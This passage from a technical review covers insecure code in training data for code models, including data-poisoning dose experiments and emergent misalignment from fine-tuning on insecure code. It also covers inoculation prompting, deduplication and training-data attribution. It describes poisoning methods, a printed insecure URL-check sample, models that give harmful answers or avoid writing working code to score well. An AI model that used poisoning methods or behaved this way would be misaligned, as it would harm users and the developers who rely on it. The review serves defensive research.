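The disadvantage of a reward is that it normally scores the whole program. If an analyser finds a 1,024-bit key, the lower score affects the probability of every token, including those in the parts that were fine, and training takes many attempts to isolate the choice that mattered. A matched pair identifies that choice immediately. Training with a reward also requires attempts that the analyser scores differently from one another, and the SecureCodeRL pilot lacked these.

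Both methods can reward a model for avoiding the task. The ProSec model trained with too few harmless pairs and the LPO model trained without the extra training on the other tokens had low vulnerability rates but wrote much less working code. An analyser can classify broken code as secure, so a reinforcement learning run would need functional tests to prevent the same outcome, and preferably also tests that attack the program.

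## Adding insecure examples on purpose

A filter leaves an unknown number of insecure examples in a corpus, because no analyser finds them all. Researchers who add insecure examples know how many they added and can measure how a model's output changes as that number increases. Many of these experiments study data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to change a model's behaviour, but their results are also relevant to flaws that enter a corpus by accident.

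### Dose and response in fine-tuning

In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three small models on about 690 descriptions, each paired with a short piece of Python code. They replaced the code in 5 to 40 of the pairs with an insecure version that did the same job, and left the descriptions unchanged. Each run used insecure code from only one of three groups: untrusted input (such as SQL injection), insecure configuration (such as skipping certificate checks) or data protection (such as short keys). They then gave each model 33 or 34 descriptions of code prone to the same group of weaknesses and checked every answer by hand. The table shows the share of insecure answers after training with 20 insecure pairs, or 2.9% of the set. The share was zero when the training set had no insecure pairs.

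| Model | Untrusted input | Insecure configuration | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq (not pretrained) | 8.8% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| CodeBERT | 11.8% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| CodeT5+ | 41.2% | 36.4% | 33.3% |

For the two pretrained models, every five additional insecure pairs raised the rate by about 5.3 percentage points on average. The highest rate in any run was about 81%, although insecure pairs never made up more than 5.8% of the training set.

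These rates far exceed the dose measured against the whole set, but a model that matches frequencies should match those of similar requests, and few of the 690 pairs were similar. The dataset has only 73 insecure examples each for configuration and data protection. If the 33 test descriptions for each group came from these, about 40 were left for training, and 20 insecure pairs were half of the relevant examples. The pretrained models' rates of 27% to 36% would then be lower than the dose. For untrusted input, the same calculation gives a dose of about 27%; CodeBERT's rate is below that and CodeT5+'s is above it. The comparison is rough because other safe code in the set may also have been relevant, which would lower these doses.

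The sets are tiny, and each rate is based on about 33 answers. Improta and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the poisoning study, later described such sets as unrepresentative of the data developers use in practice.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used a much stronger model and more bad data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples, varied the share with overtly incorrect answers, and had a language model grade the resulting models' answers to 100 new questions.

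| Incorrect share of the training data | Answers graded poor or dangerous |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 49% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that even 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance, but their coding results don't show this. A test of 100 questions is too small to distinguish rates of 3% or 5% from the original 4%. The steep rise above 50% is roughly what greedy decoding would produce, and they tested at temperature 0. The grades also measure general quality, so an answer with a subtle security flaw could have passed as acceptable. The table may therefore understate how much insecure code the model wrote.

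In the synthetic data of Saqib and colleagues, 37.4% of programs were flawed and 30.7% of the output was insecure, a result between these two. The share of insecure output therefore seems unlikely to be a fixed proportion of the share of flawed data. It depends on how many sound examples answer the same kind of request, what the model had already learned and how it samples tokens.

Some alterations to training data can harm a model even when they affect only a small share of it. *Train in Vain* (2026) tested a way for owners to protect their datasets by altering code so that it still works but is poor training material. It found that altering 1% of the data was enough to cancel the benefit of fine-tuning StarCoderBase, and that at 10% the fine-tuned models did clearly worse than the baseline. However, these alterations were designed to do harm, and the tests measured whether the models' code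 worked, not whether it was secure.

### 250 documents in a corpus of any size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a fixed number of bad examples can remain effective as a corpus grows. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, gave the larger models proportionally more data, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

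This is close to what frequency matching predicts. The phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so gibberish follows it every time, however much other text the corpus contains. The model only has to see enough examples to learn the link. A request like "encrypt a string" is different because the corpus contains thousands of other programs that do this, so 250 bad ones would be a small minority.

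The result is more worrying for rare requests. If a little-known library has 300 public examples and most of them skip a security check, adding a trillion tokens of unrelated code would do little to stop a model from skipping it too. This is an extrapolation, since Souly and colleagues tested gibberish, a switch from English to German and compliance with harmful requests, but not insecure code. They also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the language switch.

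There is still little evidence on poisoning and code security. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024) lists seven earlier reviews of language models and code security. Only one covers poisoning, and it deals with code tasks in general.

### When insecure code changes more than code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which few people had expected. These answers included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what a model's developers and users want.

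*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) prints one of the training examples. The user wants a script that fetches alerts from a web address, and the answer includes these lines, slightly shortened here:

```python
allowed_urls = re.compile(r"https://[\w-]+.mycompany.com")
if allowed_urls.match(url):
    resp = requests.get(url)
```

The pattern should accept only addresses that belong to the company. But an unescaped dot matches any character, so `https://evil-mycompany.com` also passes, and an attacker could register that name. Any tired programmer could make this mistake, but unlike a repository, the dataset has a flaw in every answer.

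The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Among the other models in the original study, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed the effect most clearly, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

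Two control datasets help explain the finding. One paired the same requests with secure answers. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the models broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and the effect came from examples in which a user asks for help and receives harmful code without being told it is harmful.

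### Replications

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with newly generated insecure answers. They also produced it by rewarding a reasoning model for insecure code during reinforcement learning. When they mixed secure and insecure code in training sets of 6,000 answers, 75% insecure code was enough to cause mild misalignment, while 25% was enough when the bad answers were wrong health advice instead.

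Open models were less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them twice on secure code and twice on insecure code, then compared how they completed 240 sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest instruction-tuned models, became significantly more misaligned from insecure code in both runs. Three others did in one run. GPT-4o showed the effect again.

They also saved the models at intervals during training. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before any misalignment appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of it after eight steps, or about 1,000 examples. Stopping training early therefore prevents misalignment but not insecure code, and a model that behaves well in conversation may already tend to write insecure code.

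Ouyang and colleagues found no misalignment at any share of bad code, even 90%. They tested at temperature 0, which could also explain this result. If a model gives a harmful answer to a question 6% or even 20% of the time when sampled, greedy decoding will normally return a harmless one.

Whether a model looks harmless can also depend on the form of the question. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the eight selected questions again. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time with up to 90% insecure code in the mixture. When the models were also told to write each answer as a Python string inside a code template, the rate rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for GPT-4o trained on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. The ordinary conversations had taught the models to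 behave well in ordinary conversation, but the coding format still brought out misaligned answers.

Later training on good examples works better. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o back to almost normal on their questions with only about 120 secure answers. In the tests with the coding template, training on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the template.

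### Why it might happen

The OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. The feature became more active after training on bad answers. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

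In their explanation, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. A malicious helper is more likely than a careful one to give insecure answers without warning. Fine-tuning can therefore lower the loss by making the whole malicious character more active, which can also change the model's answers on subjects other than code. The control, in which users openly request insecure code, fits this account because a well-meaning teacher would write the same answers.

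*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features back to web documents, including many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but it did occur after training on requests and answers that a model had generated from the same content.

### Labelling insecure code instead of deleting it

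If the request changes what a model learns from an insecure answer, a developer could keep insecure examples and label them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a form of this. During training, they added an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then removed it afterwards. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals.

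Using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with the insecure code dataset greatly reduced emergent misalignment. A prompt describing a model whose code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a similar-looking prompt that did not mention errors had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training on them changes the model less. Suppose the model is choosing between two options and gives the unwanted one a probability of *q*. For an example containing that option, the loss function pushes the model towards it with a strength of 1 − *q*, measured on the log-odds scale. The push is 0.9 when *q* is 0.1, but only 0.1 if the instruction raises *q* to 0.9 before training starts.

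The inoculated models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed, which limits the method's use for code security. Tan and colleagues think this may be because their instruction described malice in general rather than the habit of writing insecure code. Another possible reason is that every coding answer in the dataset was insecure, so the model had no examples of what to write without the instruction.

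Another of their demonstrations is more relevant to real corpora, which also contain sound code. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were half Spanish and half French, and labelled only the Spanish ones. The model then reliably answered in French. When trained without labels, it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time.

In the earlier example of 60 ECB programs and 40 GCM programs, suppose an analyser finds 30 of the ECB programs and someone adds "insecure version" to their descriptions. The plain description now covers 30 ECB programs and 40 GCM programs. At best, the model keeps the two descriptions apart and responds to the plain one as if the 30 labelled programs had been deleted. Labelling therefore misses every flaw the analyser misses, and it protects plain requests no better than deletion would. Its advantage over deletion is that the flawed code stays available for teaching the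 model to recognise weaknesses and for building training pairs.

But models don't perfectly separate examples that are described differently, which is the main argument for deleting insecure ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained on the dataset in which users openly ask for insecure code. GPT-4.1 seemed well behaved until they placed questions in a classroom setting similar to the one in the training data. It then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, even though the prompt stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%. Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" prompt also gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

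If labels on insecure code leak in the same way, a user who asks for code "without insecure settings" could get code like the examples that the label was meant to isolate. This is a guess, because the tests measured misalignment, not code security. An arbitrary tag that no user would type might leak less, but in Tan and colleagues' experiment, a meaningless tag on every insecure answer did not prevent misalignment. Such a tag might work better in a mixed corpus, where the model could learn its meaning from the contrast with untagged code.

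Code from public repositories always comes from someone other than the model being trained, which may matter as well. In a test with false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 was misaligned in 11.6% of cases after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's, when the instruction used in training appeared again.

The decisive experiment would be to train two models on copies of the same mixed corpus, one with the flagged functions deleted and the other with them labeled, then count the weaknesses in the code each model writes for plain requests. The experiment should also include requests that mention security, because labels are most likely to backfire there.

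### How much applies to accidental flaws

Accidental flaws differ from these datasets in ways that affect the coding habit and the broader misalignment differently.

The low overall rates of insecure code in ordinary corpora are not very reassuring about the coding habit, because it depends on the share of insecure examples among similar tasks. Improta and colleagues' retraining experiment confirms that the amounts found naturally have an effect. Variety should weaken the effect somewhat, because a corpus spreads its flaws over hundreds of types, whereas Cotroneo and colleagues concentrated their insecure examples in one group at a time. Flaws that consist of one wrong word may be weakened least. Averaged over all doses and models, data protection flaws reappeared in 28.5% of the answers and untrusted input flaws, which usually take more code, in 18.9%.

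Vulnerable code from ordinary repositories is much less likely to cause emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested this with 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real projects. They chose the functions that GPT-4o judged most insecure and had it write a request for each. Models that remained coherent after fine-tuning on this data gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, and their toxic persona feature stayed mostly inactive. The test is inconclusive because training on human-written data made GPT-4o incoherent within 5 to 10 steps in some runs, so the coherent versions may have seen few of the functions. Still, the result is consistent with the finding that human-written villain stories did not reliably cause misalignment.

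Synthetic instruction data is a more plausible source of misalignment. It pairs requests with a language model's answers, the same format that caused misalignment in these experiments, and its flaw rate can be high, as in Saqib and colleagues' unrevised data. Those flaws were accidental, and most of the programs around them were sound, so the share of insecure code is well below the 75% that produced mild misalignment in the OpenAI mixtures. But models trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversation showed misalignment at 20% and even 5% insecure code when the questions looked like coding tasks. A developer who trains on synthetic instruction data should therefore also ask the safety questions in a coding format, and should scan the model's code separately, because the model can start writing insecure code long before it shows any sign of misalignment.

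## Provenance, deduplication and quality filters in large corpora

Most of the experiments so far cleaned or added at most a few million examples. A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of files, so developers can run only operations that need little compute per file, such as looking up a hash, comparing short fingerprints or running a small scoring model. Developers adopted most of these operations to remove junk and repetition, and any effect on security is a by-product.

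### From a content hash to a repaired file

Git computes a file's hash from its length and content alone:

```python
import hashlib

def git_hash(data):
    header = b"blob %d\0" % len(data)
    return hashlib.sha1(header + data).hexdigest()
```

A file's hash depends only on its content, so identical copies have the same hash in every repository, whatever their names or dates. World of Code, the archive that Jahanshahi and Mockus used to audit The Stack v2, links each hash to the commits that created that content, the commits that changed it, and the projects that contain it. It sorts the projects by date, so the first one is the earliest known source.

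Suppose a corpus contains the vulnerable libpng file from before August 2017, taken from a game that bundled the library. A program could replace it as follows:

1. Take the file's hash, which The Stack v2 already lists.
2. Look up every commit that changed this content. The game's developers never touched their copy, but the libpng developers changed the same content in their own repository, so their commit appears.
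3. Check whether the commit message contains a CVE number or a word such as "fix", if only repairs are wanted.
4. Take the hash of the new version and search again, because someone may have repaired that version too.
5. Stop at a version with no successor, check its licence and put it in the corpus in place of the old file.

The search for a file's newer version often turns up more than one. In Jahanshahi and Mockus's sample of the full dataset, 788,059 outdated files had a total of 1,462,363 newer versions, presumably because different projects had edited the same file in different ways. A developer therefore needs a rule for choosing among them. It seems sensible to follow the project where the file first appeared, but The Stack v2 often names a different repository. About 15% of its files appear in more than one project, and for 67% of those, World of Code records an earlier source than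 the one listed. The licence can be wrong for the same reason. The dataset lists about a million files as permissively licensed although their earliest known source has a restrictive licence.

Jahanshahi and Mockus recommend applying every update, because commit messages don't reliably show which ones are fixes. This would also replace many outdated API calls. An update can introduce a new bug, but they argue that most don't. Applying every update would affect one in ten files in the cleaned version, whereas replacing only the files with a known CVE would affect one in 4,400 and barely change how a model generally writes code.

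Replacing files with their later versions corrects only what somebody has already changed, so it misses unnoticed flaws and can't improve the many files that nobody ever revised. If a project solves a problem by deleting a file, there is no later version to copy. Sometimes the repair is in another file, for example when a team adds a permission check to the code that calls a function. Developers must also repeat the search for later versions regularly, because people keep finding flaws in versions that looked sound.

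Hashes are also fragile, because one extra space gives a file a new hash. A reformatted copy of the libpng file would therefore have no link to the repair. A cleaning pipeline can break the link in the same way. The open training recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) strips licence notices and automatically generated headers from files, and *MidTool* (2026), a recipe for teaching models to use tools, turns notebooks into plain Python. A developer who wants to look up a file's history later has to store its original Git hash before making such changes.

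### How MinHash finds near-copies

Near-deduplication handles small differences better because it compares the text itself. A program breaks each file into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of, say, five tokens. The Jaccard similarity *s* of two files is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two files combined.

Comparing every pair among 583 million files would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. MinHash avoids this by giving each file a short signature. The program applies a hash function to all of a file's shingles and keeps the smallest result. Across two files, each shingle is equally likely to produce the smallest result, and the files have the same minimum exactly when both contain the shingle that produced it. The probability that their minimums match is therefore *s*. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each file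 a signature of 100 numbers.

The program then divides the signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers each and puts files with an identical band into the same bucket. Files that share at least one bucket become candidates for removal. All *r* numbers in a band match with probability sʳ, so a band fails to match with probability 1 − sʳ, and all *b* bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. Two files therefore become candidates with probability

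1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

With r = 5 and b = 20, this gives the following values.

| Similarity | Probability of becoming candidates |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9996 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 |

Developers choose *r* and *b* so that the probability rises steeply around the similarity threshold they want. According to *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026), the first version of The Stack used a threshold of 0.85 and compared single tokens. For its SantaCoder model, BigCode switched to five-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7, which removed another 16% to 20% of files. The Stack v2 kept these settings, with 256 hash functions.

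A security fix usually changes far too little of a file for deduplication to treat the two versions as different. If a file has 1,000 tokens and 996 distinct five-token shingles, changing one token in the middle, such as the name of a hash function, replaces five shingles. The two versions then share 991 of 1,001 shingles, a similarity of 0.99. The deduplication program will almost certainly group them together and keep only one.

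Deduplication does not remove an idiom that many people typed independently, so a thousand programmers who each wrote their own ECB function will leave a thousand files in the corpus. If every word and symbol counts as a token, `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)` has ten tokens and so six shingles. Two files of 1,000 tokens that share only this call have 6 of 1,986 shingles in common, a similarity of 0.003. The probability that they become candidates for deduplication is about one in 200 billion.

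Deduplication can even raise the share of insecure code. Suppose those 1,000 ECB files stand beside 1,000 files that use GCM, of which 901 are copies of one well-written helper. Keeping only one of those copies leaves 100 GCM files, and the share of ECB rises from 50% to 91%. The effect on security depends on whether people copied the sound code or the flawed code more often.

Pasted fragments also survive deduplication if the rest of the file differs. Chopra deduplicated the current code of 306 repositories and then searched for repeated passages of at least 128 bytes. In the median repository, 4.5% of the source code still lay inside passages copied from its other files. Finding these passages requires a search for repeated strings, which takes more computation than comparing signatures. Deduplicating whole repositories, as DeepSeek-Coder's developers did, would also leave an old library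 file in place wherever the project around it was different enough.

### Which copy the program keeps

Chopra tested which version of a file deduplication keeps by running BigCode's published script on complete project histories. The script keeps the first file it reads from each group of duplicates. Chopra sorted the files by hash, so a version's age did not affect whether it was kept.

| | Random sample of 306 projects | Mature projects |
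|---|---|---|
| Size of the full history, compared with the current code | 19 times | 89 times |
| Size after near-deduplication | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Files whose current version remained | 52% | 40% |
| The same, keeping the newest in each group | 94% | 94% |
| Size when keeping the newest | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |

The mature set has 25 projects in the first row and 10 in the others. Exact deduplication removed almost nothing because nearly every version has a different hash. Putting the newest version first solved most of the problem with very little overhead. Chopra did not train models on the results or count vulnerabilities, so the security benefit is inferred from later versions containing the repairs.

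Corpora such as The Stack v2 hold only one snapshot of each repository, so the deduplication script chooses between copies in different projects. Chopra expects the same problem there but did not measure it. BigCode's large-scale program for The Stack v2 has an option to rank copies by licence, then stars, then forks, then date. With this option, the program would keep the vulnerable libpng file from a popular game over the repaired one from a little-known project if both projects had equally good licences.

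Ranking near-duplicates by date first would help less across projects than within one, because someone who pastes a file from 2016 into a new repository in 2024 gives old code a recent date. Version history is a better guide. If a hash lookup shows that a repair turned one file in a group into another, the program can keep the repaired file regardless of when anybody copied it. This would need lookups only for files already in a group.

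Removing benchmark solutions from training data keeps tests fair but can make the data less secure. SWE-bench tests whether coding agents can reproduce 2,294 real repairs from 12 Python projects, so developers try to remove those repairs from training data. Chopra found that a repair was still present in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed. A filter that runs before deduplication would delete all of those versions, and a deduplication program that keeps the newest remaining version would then keep the last one with the bug. Few files are affected and most of the bugs aren't vulnerabilities, but a company that built a similar benchmark from security repairs could remove exactly the examples a model needs to learn to write secure code.

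Data that teaches a model to edit code should include both the earlier and the later version, so developers don't have to choose between them. For *Seed-Coder*, ByteDance Seed (2025) prepared about 100 billion tokens of commits in which the model gets the commit message and the earlier code and has to predict the change. When a commit repairs a flaw, the model receives the flawed code and learns to produce the repair. Chopra advises removing benchmark repairs from this data too.

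### Stars and rules about form

After removing copies, developers try to keep the better files. The simplest method is to count a repository's stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. The usual reference on whether this works is BigCode's 2023 paper "SantaCoder: don't reach for the stars!", which found that selecting files from repositories with at least five stars made the model worse. Jahanshahi and Mockus cite it when they conclude that choosing by stars or forks appears ineffective. The experiment measured a small model's programming ability, so it does not settle whether starred repositories contain safer code.

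Developers still use stars to filter repositories. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a corpus limited to repositories with at least 10 stars, and ByteDance took its commits from repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. The last two conditions make more sense for security, since the developers of a maintained project have had a chance to fix their mistakes. Stars apply to a whole repository, however, and a popular project can include an old library that nobody looks at.

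Heuristic rules examine the file itself. *MidTool* adapts rules from the open model StarCoder that check the number of lines, their average and maximum length, and the share of letters. *Every Sample Matters* (2025), on the code model Ling-Coder-Lite, also starts from StarCoder's rules, which limit lines to 1,000 characters and average line length to 100. Such rules take very little compute and catch data files, minified scripts and machine-generated tables. Like the similar filters that Chen and colleagues applied for Codex in 2021, they do not detect insecure code, because it looks like any other code by these measures.

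*MidTool* also filters by folder. From repositories that pass, it keeps only documentation-like folders, such as `docs`, `examples` and `tutorials`. This suits its purpose of teaching models to use tools. But example code often omits error handling or includes a hardcoded password to keep the lesson short, so a corpus of examples could well contain more of these flaws than a corpus of finished programs.

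Some rules do address a defect directly. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* drops Python 2 code, and the whole repository if most of it is Python 2. This should remove many programs that import `urllib2`. It also keeps only repositories where enough files import one another (at least 20% for most languages) and places each file near the files it imports. A function without a permission check may then appear near the file that performs the check, which would help with misleading examples such as the invoice function described earlier.

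### Learned scores and rewriting

Rule-based filters can't detect whether code makes sense. ByteDance gives the example of a neatly documented function that prints a message for each range of temperatures. Its first branch runs only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible, but a rule that favors comments and short functions would accept it.

To filter out low-quality code, ByteDance had the language model DeepSeek-V2-Chat rate 222,066 files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. It then trained a much smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to predict those ratings. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.91 points on a scale from 0 to 10. ByteDance ran the smaller model over the whole collection and discarded roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of files.

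The rating prompt is public and has no criterion for security. Its criteria are comments, good names, consistent formatting, little repetition and no syntax or logical errors. The ECB function from the opening examples would meet nearly all of them, and one more comment would improve its rating. The score could still help indirectly if careless programmers write both untidy and insecure code, but a single dangerous argument in a tidy file is unlikely to put the file in the bottom tenth.

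The quality score applies only to files that remain after deduplication. Removing copies and files with syntax errors cut ByteDance's raw data by about 98%, far more than the scoring model did. For a corpus built this way, the rule for choosing which copy to keep may affect security more than the quality score does.

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar scorer, which treats files above 6 as high quality and those between 2.5 and 6 as medium. Its developers also used a language model, DeepSeek V3.2, to rewrite answers to competitive programming problems. Rewriting produced the largest gains in Fujii and colleagues' experiments, and it is the only one of these methods that could turn an insecure example into a secure one. It could also spread the rewriting model's own coding patterns across millions of files. A rewritten file has a new hash and no history, so nobody can find a later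 fix for it unless the developer stored the original's hash.

### Which pipelines look for vulnerabilities

*aiXcoder-7B* (2024) describes a pipeline that checks for vulnerabilities. After parsing every file, its developers ran SonarQube, which they describe as detecting defects, vulnerabilities and code smells, and deleted the files it flagged. This shows that a developer can run a static analyser on a pretraining corpus, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model. However, deleting a whole file also discards its sound functions, even if only one line was flagged.

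| Pipeline | What its described checks on code look for |
|---|---|
| *aiXcoder-7B* | Syntax errors, defects, vulnerabilities, code smells, personal information |
| *Every Sample Matters* | Unusual form, low general quality |
| *Seed-Coder* | Syntax errors, poor structure, logical errors |
| *daVinci-LLM* | Few stars, low-quality or uninformative files |
| *JoyAI-LLM Flash* | Obvious noise, low general quality |
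| *MidTool* | Unusual form, files outside documentation folders |
| *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* | Restrictive licences, Python 2, unconnected files |

None of the checks listed for the other six looks for vulnerabilities, although developers may run checks they don't describe. A score for general code quality could also occasionally penalise an obvious flaw.

Other common checks are of limited use for removing insecure code. A malware scanner looks for code written to do harm, not for ordinary software with a mistake such as an SQL injection flaw. A licence check concerns the right to use the code. A secret scanner finds real passwords and keys, and removing them protects their owners. But if the pipeline replaces a password with a placeholder and keeps the file, the model still learns to put passwords in source code.

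### Tracing one output to its training data

If a model writes ECB code, a developer might want to find and delete the training examples responsible. The direct way to measure an example's influence is to train the model again without it and see how the output changes. With hundreds of millions of files this is impossible, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. In the notation of Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of a training example *z* on an output *z′* is

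I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, and its gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on *z* responds to a small change in each model parameter. The Hessian H describes how the average loss over the training data curves around the trained model, which affects how far the parameters would move if one example were removed. Dividing I by the number of training examples gives the estimated increase in the loss on *z′* after deleting *z*.

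The earlier corpus of 60 ECB and 40 GCM programs is small enough to check the influence estimate by hand. A model whose only parameter is the log-odds of ECB would give ECB a probability of 0.6. The gradient of the loss on an ECB program is then −0.4, and the curvature is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The influence of one ECB program on another is (−0.4)² / 0.24 = 0.667, so deleting one ECB program from the 100 should raise the loss on ECB by 0.00667. Retraining would give ECB a probability of 59/99 and raise the loss by 0.00676, which is very close to the estimate.

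The example also shows why a common idiom cannot be traced to a single file. All 60 ECB programs have the same influence, and deleting any one of them lowers the probability of ECB by only 0.4 percentage points. In a corpus a thousand times larger with the same proportions, the effect would be 0.0004 points.

The formula is harder to apply to real models. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss where the curve rises in every direction, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate this assumption. The Hessian of a large model is also too big to compute, so researchers approximate it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. An effect of 0.0004 points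 would be too small to detect among those differences. In one of their small demonstrations, deleting an example hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary far more between training runs. A method that estimates only the average effect would miss this change.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence estimates identify the right training examples. They trained small language models with and without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and chose test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right. They then ranked the training sentences by influence. With the best method, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the relevant pattern for one construction beginning with "there", but only 30% did for reflexive words such as "himself", and at most 35% contained the relevant fact. Plain keyword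 search found the reflexive sentences every time, although influence functions did better than keyword search on facts.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the question in some way. For example, a sentence that mentions only Paris can support the answer that Paris is the capital of France. Something similar probably happens in code, where a program that uses ECB for one purpose could contribute to a model's use of it for another. But a developer who deleted every top-ranked file would lose much harmless material.

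The best results came from comparing each training sentence's influence on a correct answer with its influence on an otherwise identical wrong one. Code has natural pairs like this, such as the same function written with ECB and with GCM. A missing check is harder to trace, because the examples responsible for it have only the absence of that check in common.

Tests with planted examples give mixed evidence on whether unsafe completions can be traced to the training data behind them. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that typically hid 20 malicious examples among 80,000 clean fine-tuning files. The researchers avoided using gradients because developers seldom keep them. Instead, a language model described the unsafe behaviour in a reported completion, a search program found similar functions in the training files, and the language model judged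 which of them behaved the same way. They report high accuracy against ten kinds of attack. Matching code is good evidence in this setting because an attacker planted it. In an ordinary corpus, the same method applied to ECB would return thousands of files written without malicious intent, with no basis for singling one out as the source.

*TRACEPROP* (Nautiyal, 2026) found that gradient-based attribution did no better on planted malicious examples and wrongly labelled ones than simple measures such as the size of an example's gradient. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to reward a model with 1.5 billion parameters for answering one nonsense word with another. The cause of this habit was known because retraining without the rewarded attempts had weakened it in a closely matched earlier experiment. Yet ranking the training steps by gradient size,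 ignoring the habit itself, matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs. Results for individual attempts varied between runs. Developers of code models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so tracing these models' output may be harder still.

Attribution estimates are starting to require less computation. Nautiyal's *TRACEPROP* records the information it needs during training and added 2.6% to the time for fine-tuning a model with a billion parameters, whereas existing tools often need one or two further passes over the data. Checking the estimates still takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours on retraining to validate theirs, and Sindlinger and colleagues put the data in that study at no more than about 100 million tokens. Without such checks, the result can depend on the choice of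 method, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a dataset.

Tracing generated code to its source is most practical when a model reproduces a long and unusual passage, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did with vulnerable project code in tests by Wu and colleagues. A text search of the corpus could then find the source, and a hash lookup could show whether a repaired version exists. Only someone with access to the training data can do this, and He and colleagues list provenance and controlled attribution among the field's open needs. For a common idiom, a developer would learn more by removing every example that contains it and retraining, as Improta and colleagues did with the functions Semgrep flagged.
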